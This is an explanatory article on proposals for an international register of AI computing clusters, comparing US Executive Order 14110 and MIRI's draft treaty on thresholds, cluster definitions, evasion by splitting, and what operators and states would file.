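# Registering AI computing clusters with an international regulator

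## What a cluster register is and who has proposed one

A cluster register is an official list of the large groups of computer chips on which companies and governments build and run artificial intelligence (AI). An international register would require the organisations that own or run these clusters to tell an international regulator, by fixed dates, where the chips are, how much computing they can do and what they are for. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several drafts that contain a duty of this kind, mostly as part of a larger scheme to slow or halt work on the most powerful AI systems. No international register appears to be in force as of early December 2026.

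### Compute, clusters and FLOP

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on very large amounts of data and adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. Training and inference both need processing power, or compute, and use the same specialised chips. A single chip would need centuries to train a leading model, so firms connect thousands of chips. A cluster is a set of chips that share a building or a network and so can work on one task.

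*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two units used in rules about compute. Floating-point operations (FLOP) count the arithmetic in a training run, while floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or cluster. A rule about training runs therefore needs a figure in FLOP, and a rule about clusters needs one in FLOP/s or in chips. The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a thousand H100s reach roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about twelve days at full speed, or a little over three weeks at the more realistic half speed. A hundred H100s could do the same run in about four months at full speed. The size of a cluster limits how soon a run can finish, but how big the run can be also depends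 on how long the owner is willing to wait.

### Why regulators look at clusters

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods, and much of the case for regulating AI through compute rests on that difference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, gives the fullest version of this argument. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires compute, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easier to observe than software. Suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them. Supply is also concentrated, since TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence,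 adds two more bottlenecks in the *Summary* of its draft treaty, published in May 2026. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Electricity use also helps identify large computing clusters, because their demand shows up in grid connections and planning files. In June 2026, when the UN called on AI companies to disclose the environmental costs of their data centres, *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs*, an article in The Straits Times, reported a warning that by 2030 these sites could use more power than all but five countries.

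All of this works best for very large sites. The bottlenecks are in chip manufacturing, and once chips are sold they can end up almost anywhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can escape checks that depend on where the hardware is by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. A national register would miss that capacity, which is the simplest reason for wanting an international one.

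### Compute as a proxy for danger

The main doubt about this approach is that compute measures the means of building a dangerous system rather than the danger itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that a model's abilities tend to rise with its training compute, but that this observed pattern, known as the scaling laws, could fail. Better algorithms also weaken this relationship by letting developers get the same abilities from fewer operations over time. The thresholds the review collected from proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread that suggests no settled view of where danger begins.

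Supporters of compute limits mostly concede that their thresholds are imperfect. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, describes its own thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and would have member states meet at least once a year to revise them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's full draft, would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Some existing models already exceed it. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

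Their better defence of the compute threshold is that the alternatives are harder to use. Neither the quality of training data nor the design of a model has a standard measure. Tests of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but Al Ramiah and colleagues object that such tests cannot cover failures nobody has foreseen. They would keep compute as the trigger and use tests to decide when to lower the threshold.

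The trend in networking is more awkward for a register. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained a model on chips connected with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed, with comparable results. If a developer can spread one run over many modest sites, no site has to look large, and where a cluster ends depends on the legal definition.

Even so, a register depends less on the accuracy of the proxy than a ban does. If the threshold is too low, a harmless university laboratory has to file an unnecessary form under a register, whereas a ban would end its project. A threshold that is too high undermines both equally, because neither covers the dangerous cluster.

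### Clusters, chips and models

A cluster register has one entry for each site or network of chips. It shows where large amounts of computing capacity are and who runs them, before anyone has used them to train a model. It does not list loose chips in a warehouse.

A chip register has one entry for each chip and tracks it from owner to owner. One proposal would set up a non-profit body called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, to run one. Manufacturers would report every new AI chip, and buyers, renters and owners would report what happened to it, including its loss or destruction. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar system with two layers. Chip makers would report their output and sales to a supply registry, and a separate chain-of-custody record would hold each chip's owner, location, transfers and declared use. Such records would expose a company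 that is secretly stockpiling chips. However, keeping them would take a lot of work because factories make millions of these chips a year, and a list of who owns five thousand chips doesn't show whether anyone has wired them together.

A model register lists finished AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep one. Developers would file before releasing a model to the public and would check the entry twice a year. The entry would include the compute used in training and general information about the hardware, so it would partly overlap with a cluster register. The timing differs, because a developer could train a model and use it internally for months before having to file.

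### Registration, licence and cap

Registration requires the owner to inform the regulator but not to wait for approval. A licence is a permission that the owner needs before starting, and the regulator can refuse or withdraw it. A cap prohibits everything above a certain size, regardless of who owns it. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, includes all three. As McKernon and colleagues describe it, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it. Substances of high concern also need special authorisation, and the EU can restrict a substance everywhere if the risk is serious enough.

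Writers on AI differ over how closely to tie these powers together. McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licences out of their model register to limit the burden on developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the registry only to provide information. It would not block sales, but governments could use it when deciding on export licences, and separate devices in the chips would enforce caps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to move from the mildest power to a stronger one. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before granting access. The Board adds that this could enable a licensing system. Owners have some reason to be wary of even a bare register, because a regulator that knows where every large cluster is already has most of what it needs to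 start refusing permission.

### The main proposals

The proposals differ in what they would put on record and in what they want the record for.

| Proposal | What goes on record | To what end |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips | Enforcing a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| OHGOOD | AI chips and the people who own or rent them | Knowing who is able to train a high-risk model |
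| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Compute used by the customers of cloud companies | Finding developers whose models need an audit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Chip makers' output, then each chip's owner and declared use | Making it possible to pause training above a threshold |
| Scher and colleagues for MIRI, 2025 | Chip clusters, which states must gather into monitored facilities | Preventing superintelligence by limiting training and research |

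Only Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft make the cluster, or something close to it, the unit that states must report. Miotti's 2023 treaty, written with Akash Wasil, is now mainly of historical interest. It requires states to report their large concentrations of hardware to "relevant international authorities", but its definitions do not cover "large", and it leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. A state could have joined without knowing which sites to report or to whom. The treaty is clearer about the purpose of the reports, which is to let inspectors verify declared sites and detect secret ones.

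Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which public AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could have their development paused. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. States would monitor chip sales and shipments and look for data centres from a distance. These measures might well find most large clusters, but the plan has no register of clusters and no general duty on owners to declare them.

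MIRI's draft goes furthest. It covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI prices at about $500,000, and would require states to gather these chips in a small number of facilities under international oversight, as well as register them. One version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates an agency called the ISIA. In the other, a November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body keeps track of the chips. The thresholds here come from the report and its 2026 summary. According to the website version's commentary in *Article V Chip Consolidation*, governments would not have to take ownership, and large data centres could stay where they are.

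MIRI does describe a register without a cap, as an early stage. The 2026 summary sketches a path on which the United States and China would first track AI hardware at home. They would then periodically disclose to each other the hardware behind their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. Binding limits on training would come later.

Scientists from China and the West have also called for registration, but of models rather than clusters. They did so at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* counts five meetings up to London in 2026. The statement from the first, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends that domestic law make registration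 mandatory for creating, selling or using models above a certain level of capability. At the Venice meeting a year later, participants proposed that domestic safety authorities commit to model registration and disclosures through agreements with one another, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also calls for developers to demonstrate to those authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, a requirement closer to licensing than to registration.

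Governments have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 12 November they were still developing that channel and planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). As described, none of this requires cluster operators to file anything.

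## Which clusters must register

Two texts, US Executive Order 14110 and MIRI's draft treaty, define a cluster precisely enough for an owner to tell whether a particular building has to register. President Biden signed the order in October 2023 as a domestic measure, with reports going to the US government. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call it the first living example of a compute threshold and record that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Measured in H100s, the order's threshold is about six thousand times higher than the draft treaty's, and the two texts also differ on what makes a group of chips a single cluster.

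### Two definitions

The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. To qualify, a cluster had to meet three conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Network links of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) had to connect them "transitively", which means that each machine could reach every other directly or through a chain of such links. The cluster's theoretical maximum capacity for training AI had to be at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

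MIRI uses the term "covered chip cluster" for any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. The wording is the same in the report by Scher and colleagues and in *Article II* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on tasks together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so the bandwidth test should not apply to people at home.

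Both versions of the draft give examples. Three servers in the same building with eight H100s each count as a covered cluster. So do a single GB200 NVL72, which is an NVIDIA system that holds 72 chips in one rack, and every supercomputer. Two eight-chip H100 servers are not covered, because they have exactly 16 chips and the limit is "greater than 16".

The American rule applies only to clusters that meet all of its conditions, so an owner can avoid it if the cluster fails any one of them. MIRI's draft treats chips as a group if they pass any of three tests, so they count separately only if they fail all three.

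### From operations per second to chips

The American threshold is 10²⁰ operations a second, so the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the chip and the kind of arithmetic. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold. Chips work faster on shorter, less exact numbers. *Methodology*, in which the research group Epoch AI explains how it estimates the size of data centres, puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which reduces the number needed to about 50,500. Sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, doubles the speed again on paper and reduces the number to about 25,300.

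The order's wording is ambiguous. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest figure on the data sheet, and Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA normally quotes speeds with sparsity, which are double what most uses achieve. "For training AI" suggests the 8-bit figure without sparsity, since to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge most frontier training runs work that way. A company's lawyers would presumably argue for the 16-bit figure, which would exempt the most sites.

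The choice would determine whether some existing clusters must register. Six of the smaller sites in Epoch AI's data, as Globaia (2026) republished it in September, range from 11,470 H100-equivalents at an xAI cluster in Atlanta to 50,773 at a CoreWeave site in Norway. The table applies the American threshold to them, assuming that other chips gain as much speed from shorter numbers as the H100 does.

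| Number format | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ | Of the six sites, how many must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 trillion | about 101,000 | 0 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 | 1 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | about 25,300 | 5 |

At 8-bit precision, the Norwegian site exceeds the threshold by half a percent. Removing about a hundred of its 20,096 chips would take it off the list.

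Counting chips would avoid the argument about formats but would treat slow and fast chips alike. Globaia's copy of the data lists 213,211 NVIDIA H20s at Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China, ten times as many chips as at the Norwegian site. But the H20 is much slower, so these chips amount to only 31,885 H100-equivalents.

MIRI's draft defines the H100-equivalent at 16-bit precision without sparsity. It adds up the chips in a cluster using a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 with 8-bit numbers, so the format hardly matters for that chip. The draft does not specify which format to use for the score, so the choice could matter for a chip whose speed does not double when the numbers are half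 as long.

A companion rule in *Article II* counts a training run's operations either in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers therefore counts as 10²⁴ operations, so a developer cannot halve the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

### Hard cases

**Shared buildings.** The xAI cluster in Atlanta occupies part of a building that has other tenants. Under the American order, two tenants with separate networks would have two clusters, and each would compare its own with the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, chips in the same place count as one cluster even if their networks are separate. Three companies that each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same rented hall would together form a covered cluster, though no company's server would be covered on its own. The draft avoids some of the confusion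 by making the state responsible for registration, but somebody still has to tell the state what is in the hall, and the landlord may be the only one who knows.

**Linked sites.** Under the order, machines formed one cluster only if they were in "a single datacenter", however fast the links between sites. This was already a weakness. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest sites by the newsletter Data Center Richness, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Its examples include Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each of which spans more than one campus. The rule's reach would also depend heavily on how a data centre is defined, and an American owner could have argued that each building was a separate one. For its own counts, Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 km apart,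 whether or not a network joins them.

Read literally, MIRI's tests are too broad, because networked chips can count as one cluster however far apart they are. Large data centres commonly have internet connections well above 25 Gbit/s, so most of the world's commercial sites could count as a single cluster. This hardly matters for large sites, because each is far above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents on its own. But a laboratory with eight H100s and a very fast line to a cloud provider might have to register, because its chips could be counted together with the provider's. An agreed definition would need to say that a link counts only if it connects chips to each other for shared work.

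**Rented capacity.** A cloud company that owns a cluster plainly possesses it, but it is less clear whether a customer who rents the whole cluster for six months has "acquired" it. The order dealt with customers mainly through separate provisions on large training runs. MIRI's definition is based on the chips and ignores leases, so renting does not affect whether a site must register. However, the entry for a rented site may not show who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their compute from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI finds that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer can also rent modest amounts from several providers or in several countries. The register would then list each provider's site but not the customer's total.

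**Scientific supercomputers.** Germany's JUPITER Booster has 23,536 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). If each chip is equivalent to about one H100, the machine can perform 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers and sparsity, it reaches about 9.3 × 10¹⁹, still just short of the American threshold. JUPITER's capacity is nearly 1,500 times MIRI's limit.

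The case for including such machines is that their chips can do AI work, whatever they do today. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, and would cover any hardware above the limit that someone could configure to train or run AI. The drawback is that the register would contain many irrelevant entries. An older Epoch AI list has more than 500 clusters of graphics processors (chips such as the H100), but Epoch AI warns that many exist for tasks unrelated to AI and that some lack the networking for the most demanding AI work. Scientific clusters are at least a shrinking part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

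**Chips in storage.** Boxed chips are not networked, so a warehouse of them was not a cluster under the American order. MIRI's phrase "any set of AI chips" and its same-location test seem to cover the warehouse, so its register is slightly broader than a list of working clusters. The full website text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the agency certifies their destruction. Otherwise an owner could write off a thousand chips as defective and repair them later.

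The order was stricter than MIRI's draft about future clusters. Its duty extended to anyone developing a "potential" large cluster, so a company could not wait until it switched the machines on. The draft relies instead on separate tracking of new chips from the factory until someone installs them.

### Splitting and aggregation

Any size threshold gives owners a reason to stay just below it. With performance measured at 16-bit precision, an owner of 150,000 H100s could have avoided reporting them to the US government by splitting them between two halls of 75,000 with separate networks. The definition in section 4.2 of the order covered transitively connected machines, so owners could not link machines in a chain and claim that only neighbours were connected. But the section has no rule against deliberately dividing a cluster.

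MIRI's draft has several rules against evasion. Chips below the limit may stay outside registered facilities only if nobody networks or gathers them into a larger cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for forbidden training. States may not break up or reassign a group of chips to bring it below the limit. These rules depend partly on motive. A firm that opens ten small offices with 16 H100s in each may have a good business reason, and if the offices do not work together, it has no covered cluster, even though it owns 160 chips. A rule that counted all chips under common ownership would cover the firm, but it would also require registering many chips that never share a task.

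A low threshold also limits splitting, probably more than any clause about intent. To hide a project of 10,000 H100s in unregistered pieces under MIRI's limit, an owner would need 625 sites. Under the American threshold, the same project would fit in one unregistered site, and a project of 200,000 H100s would need two.

The pieces are useful only if they can work together. Chips that train one model must keep exchanging the adjustments they make to its weights. The usual methods need very fast connections for this, which is why both definitions mention bandwidth. As low-bandwidth methods like Google DeepMind's improve, a group of distant sites could stay under 25 Gbit/s and still train one model. MIRI's third test, whether chips are networked to work on tasks together, would in principle cover such a group. But applying the test requires someone to find out what the chips are doing, and nobody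 is monitoring small unregistered sites. Ansari reports that software which recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the training over several providers. He adds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking whether developers have avoided a threshold in this way.

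MIRI would address distributed training largely outside the register. Its website text lists research on distributed training among the subjects that its agency could control or ban. Without such a ban, the regulator would have to lower the threshold as the methods spread, or accept that the register's definition of a cluster will gradually become less useful.

### How many clusters, and how much of the world's compute

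The best public data come from Epoch AI, which finds large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database covers 99 sites, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A site may contain several separate networks, so it does not always correspond to a single cluster.

The five largest clusters are far above the American threshold under any interpretation of it. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 1,019,000, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic 818,000, Meta's Prometheus 770,000 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta 769,000. Together they have about 4.9 million.

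The world total is harder to estimate. Globaia's copy of the data lists 13.9 million H100-equivalents at the covered sites at the start of September, and Epoch AI estimated that month that those sites held 44% of global AI compute, which implies a world total of around 32 million. Five register entries would therefore cover about 15% of the compute that existed in September, and a somewhat smaller share of today's larger total.

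About a hundred entries would cover roughly half of the compute. The smallest of the six sites in the table has more than 11,000 H100-equivalents, so a registration threshold of 10,000 would probably catch nearly everything in Epoch AI's database, along with large sites it has not found. The other half would be harder to identify. Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, which could together hold significant compute. Some of these sites could still be large enough to register. The Norwegian site has 50,773 H100-equivalents and uses 42 megawatts, and a site with the same ratio would reach the American threshold at 16-bit precision with about 84 megawatts.

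The threshold of 101,000 H100-equivalents is also very close to the capacity of one of China's notable AI sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. That is roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents, so a rounding error could determine whether the site has to register.

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 towards 16 adds many clusters to the register but little compute. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up most of the total. They conclude that most chips are in relatively few facilities and that most clusters are small. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five would have to register under any of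 these thresholds.

Nobody has a reliable count of clusters just above 16 H100-equivalents, but a rough calculation gives the scale. If 1% of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents were in clusters averaging 50 each, those clusters alone would need 6,400 entries.

### Is 16 too low?

Critics of MIRI's draft think its limit is far stricter than the danger requires. The largest training runs known in late 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half speed with 16-bit numbers would need about two thousand years to do that much computation, and would lack the memory for a model of that size. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient and the agreement had to hold for fifty years, a limit of about 64 H100s would keep such a run out of reach.

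The arithmetic is correct, but MIRI assumes that danger begins with much smaller training runs. Its draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of those largest runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach that limit in about two years using 8-bit numbers, which makes such a run only just impractical, as they intend. Anyone who accepts the training limit therefore has little room to raise the cluster threshold above 16, though that number will seem absurd to someone who considers 10²⁴ FLOP harmless.

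The rest of the dispute is about how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of today's 5 × 10²⁶ runs in a little under six years. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

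The threefold figure is the weakest part of this argument because it predates the current generation of models, and the true rate may now be quite different. But the tenfold allowance over fifty years is harder to defend, because algorithms improving threefold a year would use it up in just over two years. The allowance is plausible only if MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms works, and critics of the cluster limit have not generally relied on the ban working.

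Scher and colleagues point out that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, but they acknowledge that enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They picked 16 partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible, but say the limit might have to come down to 8. According to a note to *Article II*, 16 is twice the original limit, which the book called clearly safe.

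A threshold of 16 seems too low for a register that only collects information. MIRI chose it for a scheme in which every chip above the limit goes into a monitored building, so whatever remains unregistered has to be harmless. A government that only wants to know who could train a frontier model would learn most of this by registering clusters of several thousand chips or more. It could lower the threshold later, once it had the staff to handle more entries.

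### Moving the threshold

Better algorithms make clusters below a fixed threshold more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. Faster chips push ordinary equipment above the threshold, which gives owners a reason to ask for a higher one. By the figures in Globaia's copy, a newer NVIDIA B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so a single server with eight B200s comes to 20 H100-equivalents and would have to register under MIRI's draft, while two servers with eight H100s each would not.

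The American threshold would also have widened in scope, from a handful of exceptional sites in 2023 to a good part of the industry now. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of almost elevenfold growth in two years. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about half the total that Epoch AI's September figures imply.

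Pistillo and colleagues argue that any compute threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. They are discussing training thresholds, but the argument also applies to thresholds for clusters. The texts differ a good deal on who would update them.

Under the American order, the Secretary of Commerce decided which clusters had to register, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The figures of 10²⁰ operations and 100 Gbit/s applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions, so the rule had a working threshold from the start, and it could be changed without a vote. The arrangement also depended on the president, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

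In both versions of MIRI's draft, the head of the international body may immediately change the size threshold for covered clusters if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the approval of an executive council. In the website version, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

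Scher and colleagues give the same power to a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, each with a veto. This arrangement is probably closer to what the two governments would accept, but it makes a lower threshold hard to keep. Either country could let an emergency reduction lapse after thirty days, before the next quarterly update of the register is due, so the newly covered clusters might never appear on it.

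None of these texts ties the threshold to a measure of algorithmic progress or chip speed. The EU's AI Act has the same gap in its threshold for training runs. Ansari notes that officials can update that threshold, but that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. A formula would spare the regulator a political fight each year, but it would need an agreed estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The argument over 16 H100s suggests that states would struggle to agree on one.

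## What is filed, and by whom

Under Article V of MIRI's draft, the state's register entry for each covered cluster must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the "associated interconnects", meaning the links that join the chips. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website and the one in the report by Scher and colleagues require the same information, but states file it with the ISIA under the first and with the Coalition Technical Body under the second. Neither version requires the state to report who owns or runs the cluster.

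### The five fields

Location is the easiest field for outsiders to check, because satellite images show whether a large building with its own substation stands at the declared spot. The draft does not specify how exact the location must be. A street address would do for a lone building, but a campus may have many halls, and an inspector needs to know which of them contain the chips. Scher and colleagues mention a useful precedent in START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. The location also helps the regulator apply the draft's suggested rule that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

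The regulator can work out a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents from the type and quantity of its chips, so the form does not need a separate box for it. The same two fields give a minimum for the site's electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A site that declares 10,000 H100s and draws 40 megawatts probably contains other hardware, though it may not be AI chips.

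The entry should name the exact model of chip, because memory as well as speed can determine whether a cluster is covered. In the report by Scher and colleagues, a set of chips also counts as a covered cluster if its total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The website version has no memory test. Neither version includes a field for memory in the entry, but the regulator could look it up from the chip model.

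The declared quantity is most useful when the regulator can compare it with sales records. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, but the records of NVIDIA and its distributors show that it bought 12,000. The other 2,000 may be spares, or the operator may have sold them or installed them elsewhere, but the regulator at least knows to ask about them. The regulator can check a government in a similar way by adding up all the entries for its country. Smuggling weakens both checks. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the makers' records would list those chips under other countries.

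Serial numbers let the register identify individual chips as well as count them. Without them, an owner could show inspectors a thousand chips at one site, truck them to a second and show them again. Serial numbers would also let the regulator trace a chip found in an undeclared cluster to the last entry that listed it. However, they would make the filing much larger. If Colossus 2, the largest cluster in Epoch AI's data, consisted entirely of NVIDIA B200s, its entry would need about 590,000 serial numbers. The words "where available" are a weakness, because a government could say that the numbers are unavailable for chips it does not want traced.

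Interconnects show what the chips can do together. Ten thousand chips with fast links can train a large model, whereas the same chips in isolated groups of eight are mostly useful for inference. Under Article VII of the website draft, the ISIA could restrict the bandwidth between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones, and its inspectors would need to know which links were there before. The draft would have to define "associated interconnects", because the phrase could cover links inside a server, links between servers or the lines that leave the building. The last of these would matter most to a regulator worried about training across several sites.

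How much each field helps depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and electricity monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but give them no rating for clusters of 100. They rate supply-chain records as very useful at every size down to 16. A register of very large sites could therefore work with only location, chip type, quantity and power. A register with a threshold as low as MIRI's would need serial numbers much more.

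### What the entry leaves out

All five fields describe hardware, but a register meant to show who could train a frontier model also has to name people and companies.

The most obvious omission from the register entry is the cluster's operator, since Article VII lists declarations by the operator among the ways to verify how a cluster is used. An inspector with a question about a missing rack would have to ask the government who runs the cluster.

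The regulator also needs the owner's name, because sellers keep records by buyer. Without it, the regulator cannot match a sale of 12,000 H100s to an address. The entry should include the owner's ultimate parent company too, since the buyer on the invoice may be an obscure subsidiary.

A field for power supply would give the capacity of the grid connection and any on-site generators. Scher and colleagues describe electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states may be more willing to share it. One reason to ask the operator is that grid records alone would miss a site that runs on its own gas turbines. Spare power also indicates plans for growth. A site with 10,000 H100s and a 200-megawatt connection has far more power than it needs, so it is probably unfinished.

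Listing major customers is the most contentious addition, but it is necessary for rented clusters. "Major" has to be defined by a number, and the simplest definition would be any customer whose rented share is itself above the registration threshold. A cloud company would then name a handful of customers at each site if the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it might have to name hundreds if the threshold were 16, including firms that only run a customer-service chatbot.

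### From operator to regulator

Under MIRI's draft, states, not companies, file the register with the international body. Scher and colleagues explain in an appendix that everyone with a cluster above the limit must first declare it to the domestic authorities, who compare the declarations with complete sales records. The state then compiles the register and sends it to the Coalition Technical Body. International inspectors would also see the sales data, but could check samples instead of reading all of it.

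Treaties usually reach private companies through national governments. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for American firms. A national authority can send police to a site or fine a company that ignores the form, which an international body usually cannot do. The authority also knows the local companies and can correct honest mistakes before it sends the filing to the international regulator.

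The drawback is that a government may itself want to hide a cluster. If a ministry deletes one entry from a list of 300, the regulator receives a plausible list of 299 and has no sign that anything is missing.

With direct filing, operators would send their entries straight to the international regulator and copy them to their government. The regulator would get the original data, and get it sooner. Officials could not introduce careless mistakes or quietly edit the entries before the regulator saw them. Direct filing would do little about a secret state project, though, because the government could order the operator not to file. And if a government classified something that the regulator's form required, a company could be unable to obey both.

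A reasonable compromise would still route filings through the national authority but stop it from altering them unnoticed. When an operator submits an entry, the filing system could immediately send the regulator a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. If the authority changed the entry before passing it on, the fingerprint would no longer match. If it passed nothing on, the regulator would have a fingerprint without an entry. The authority could still black out details for security reasons, but the regulator would know that it had done so. MIRI's website draft offers a similar but cruder safeguard by protecting employees, contractors and suppliers who tell the ISIA about false declarations, and by cancelling any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them.

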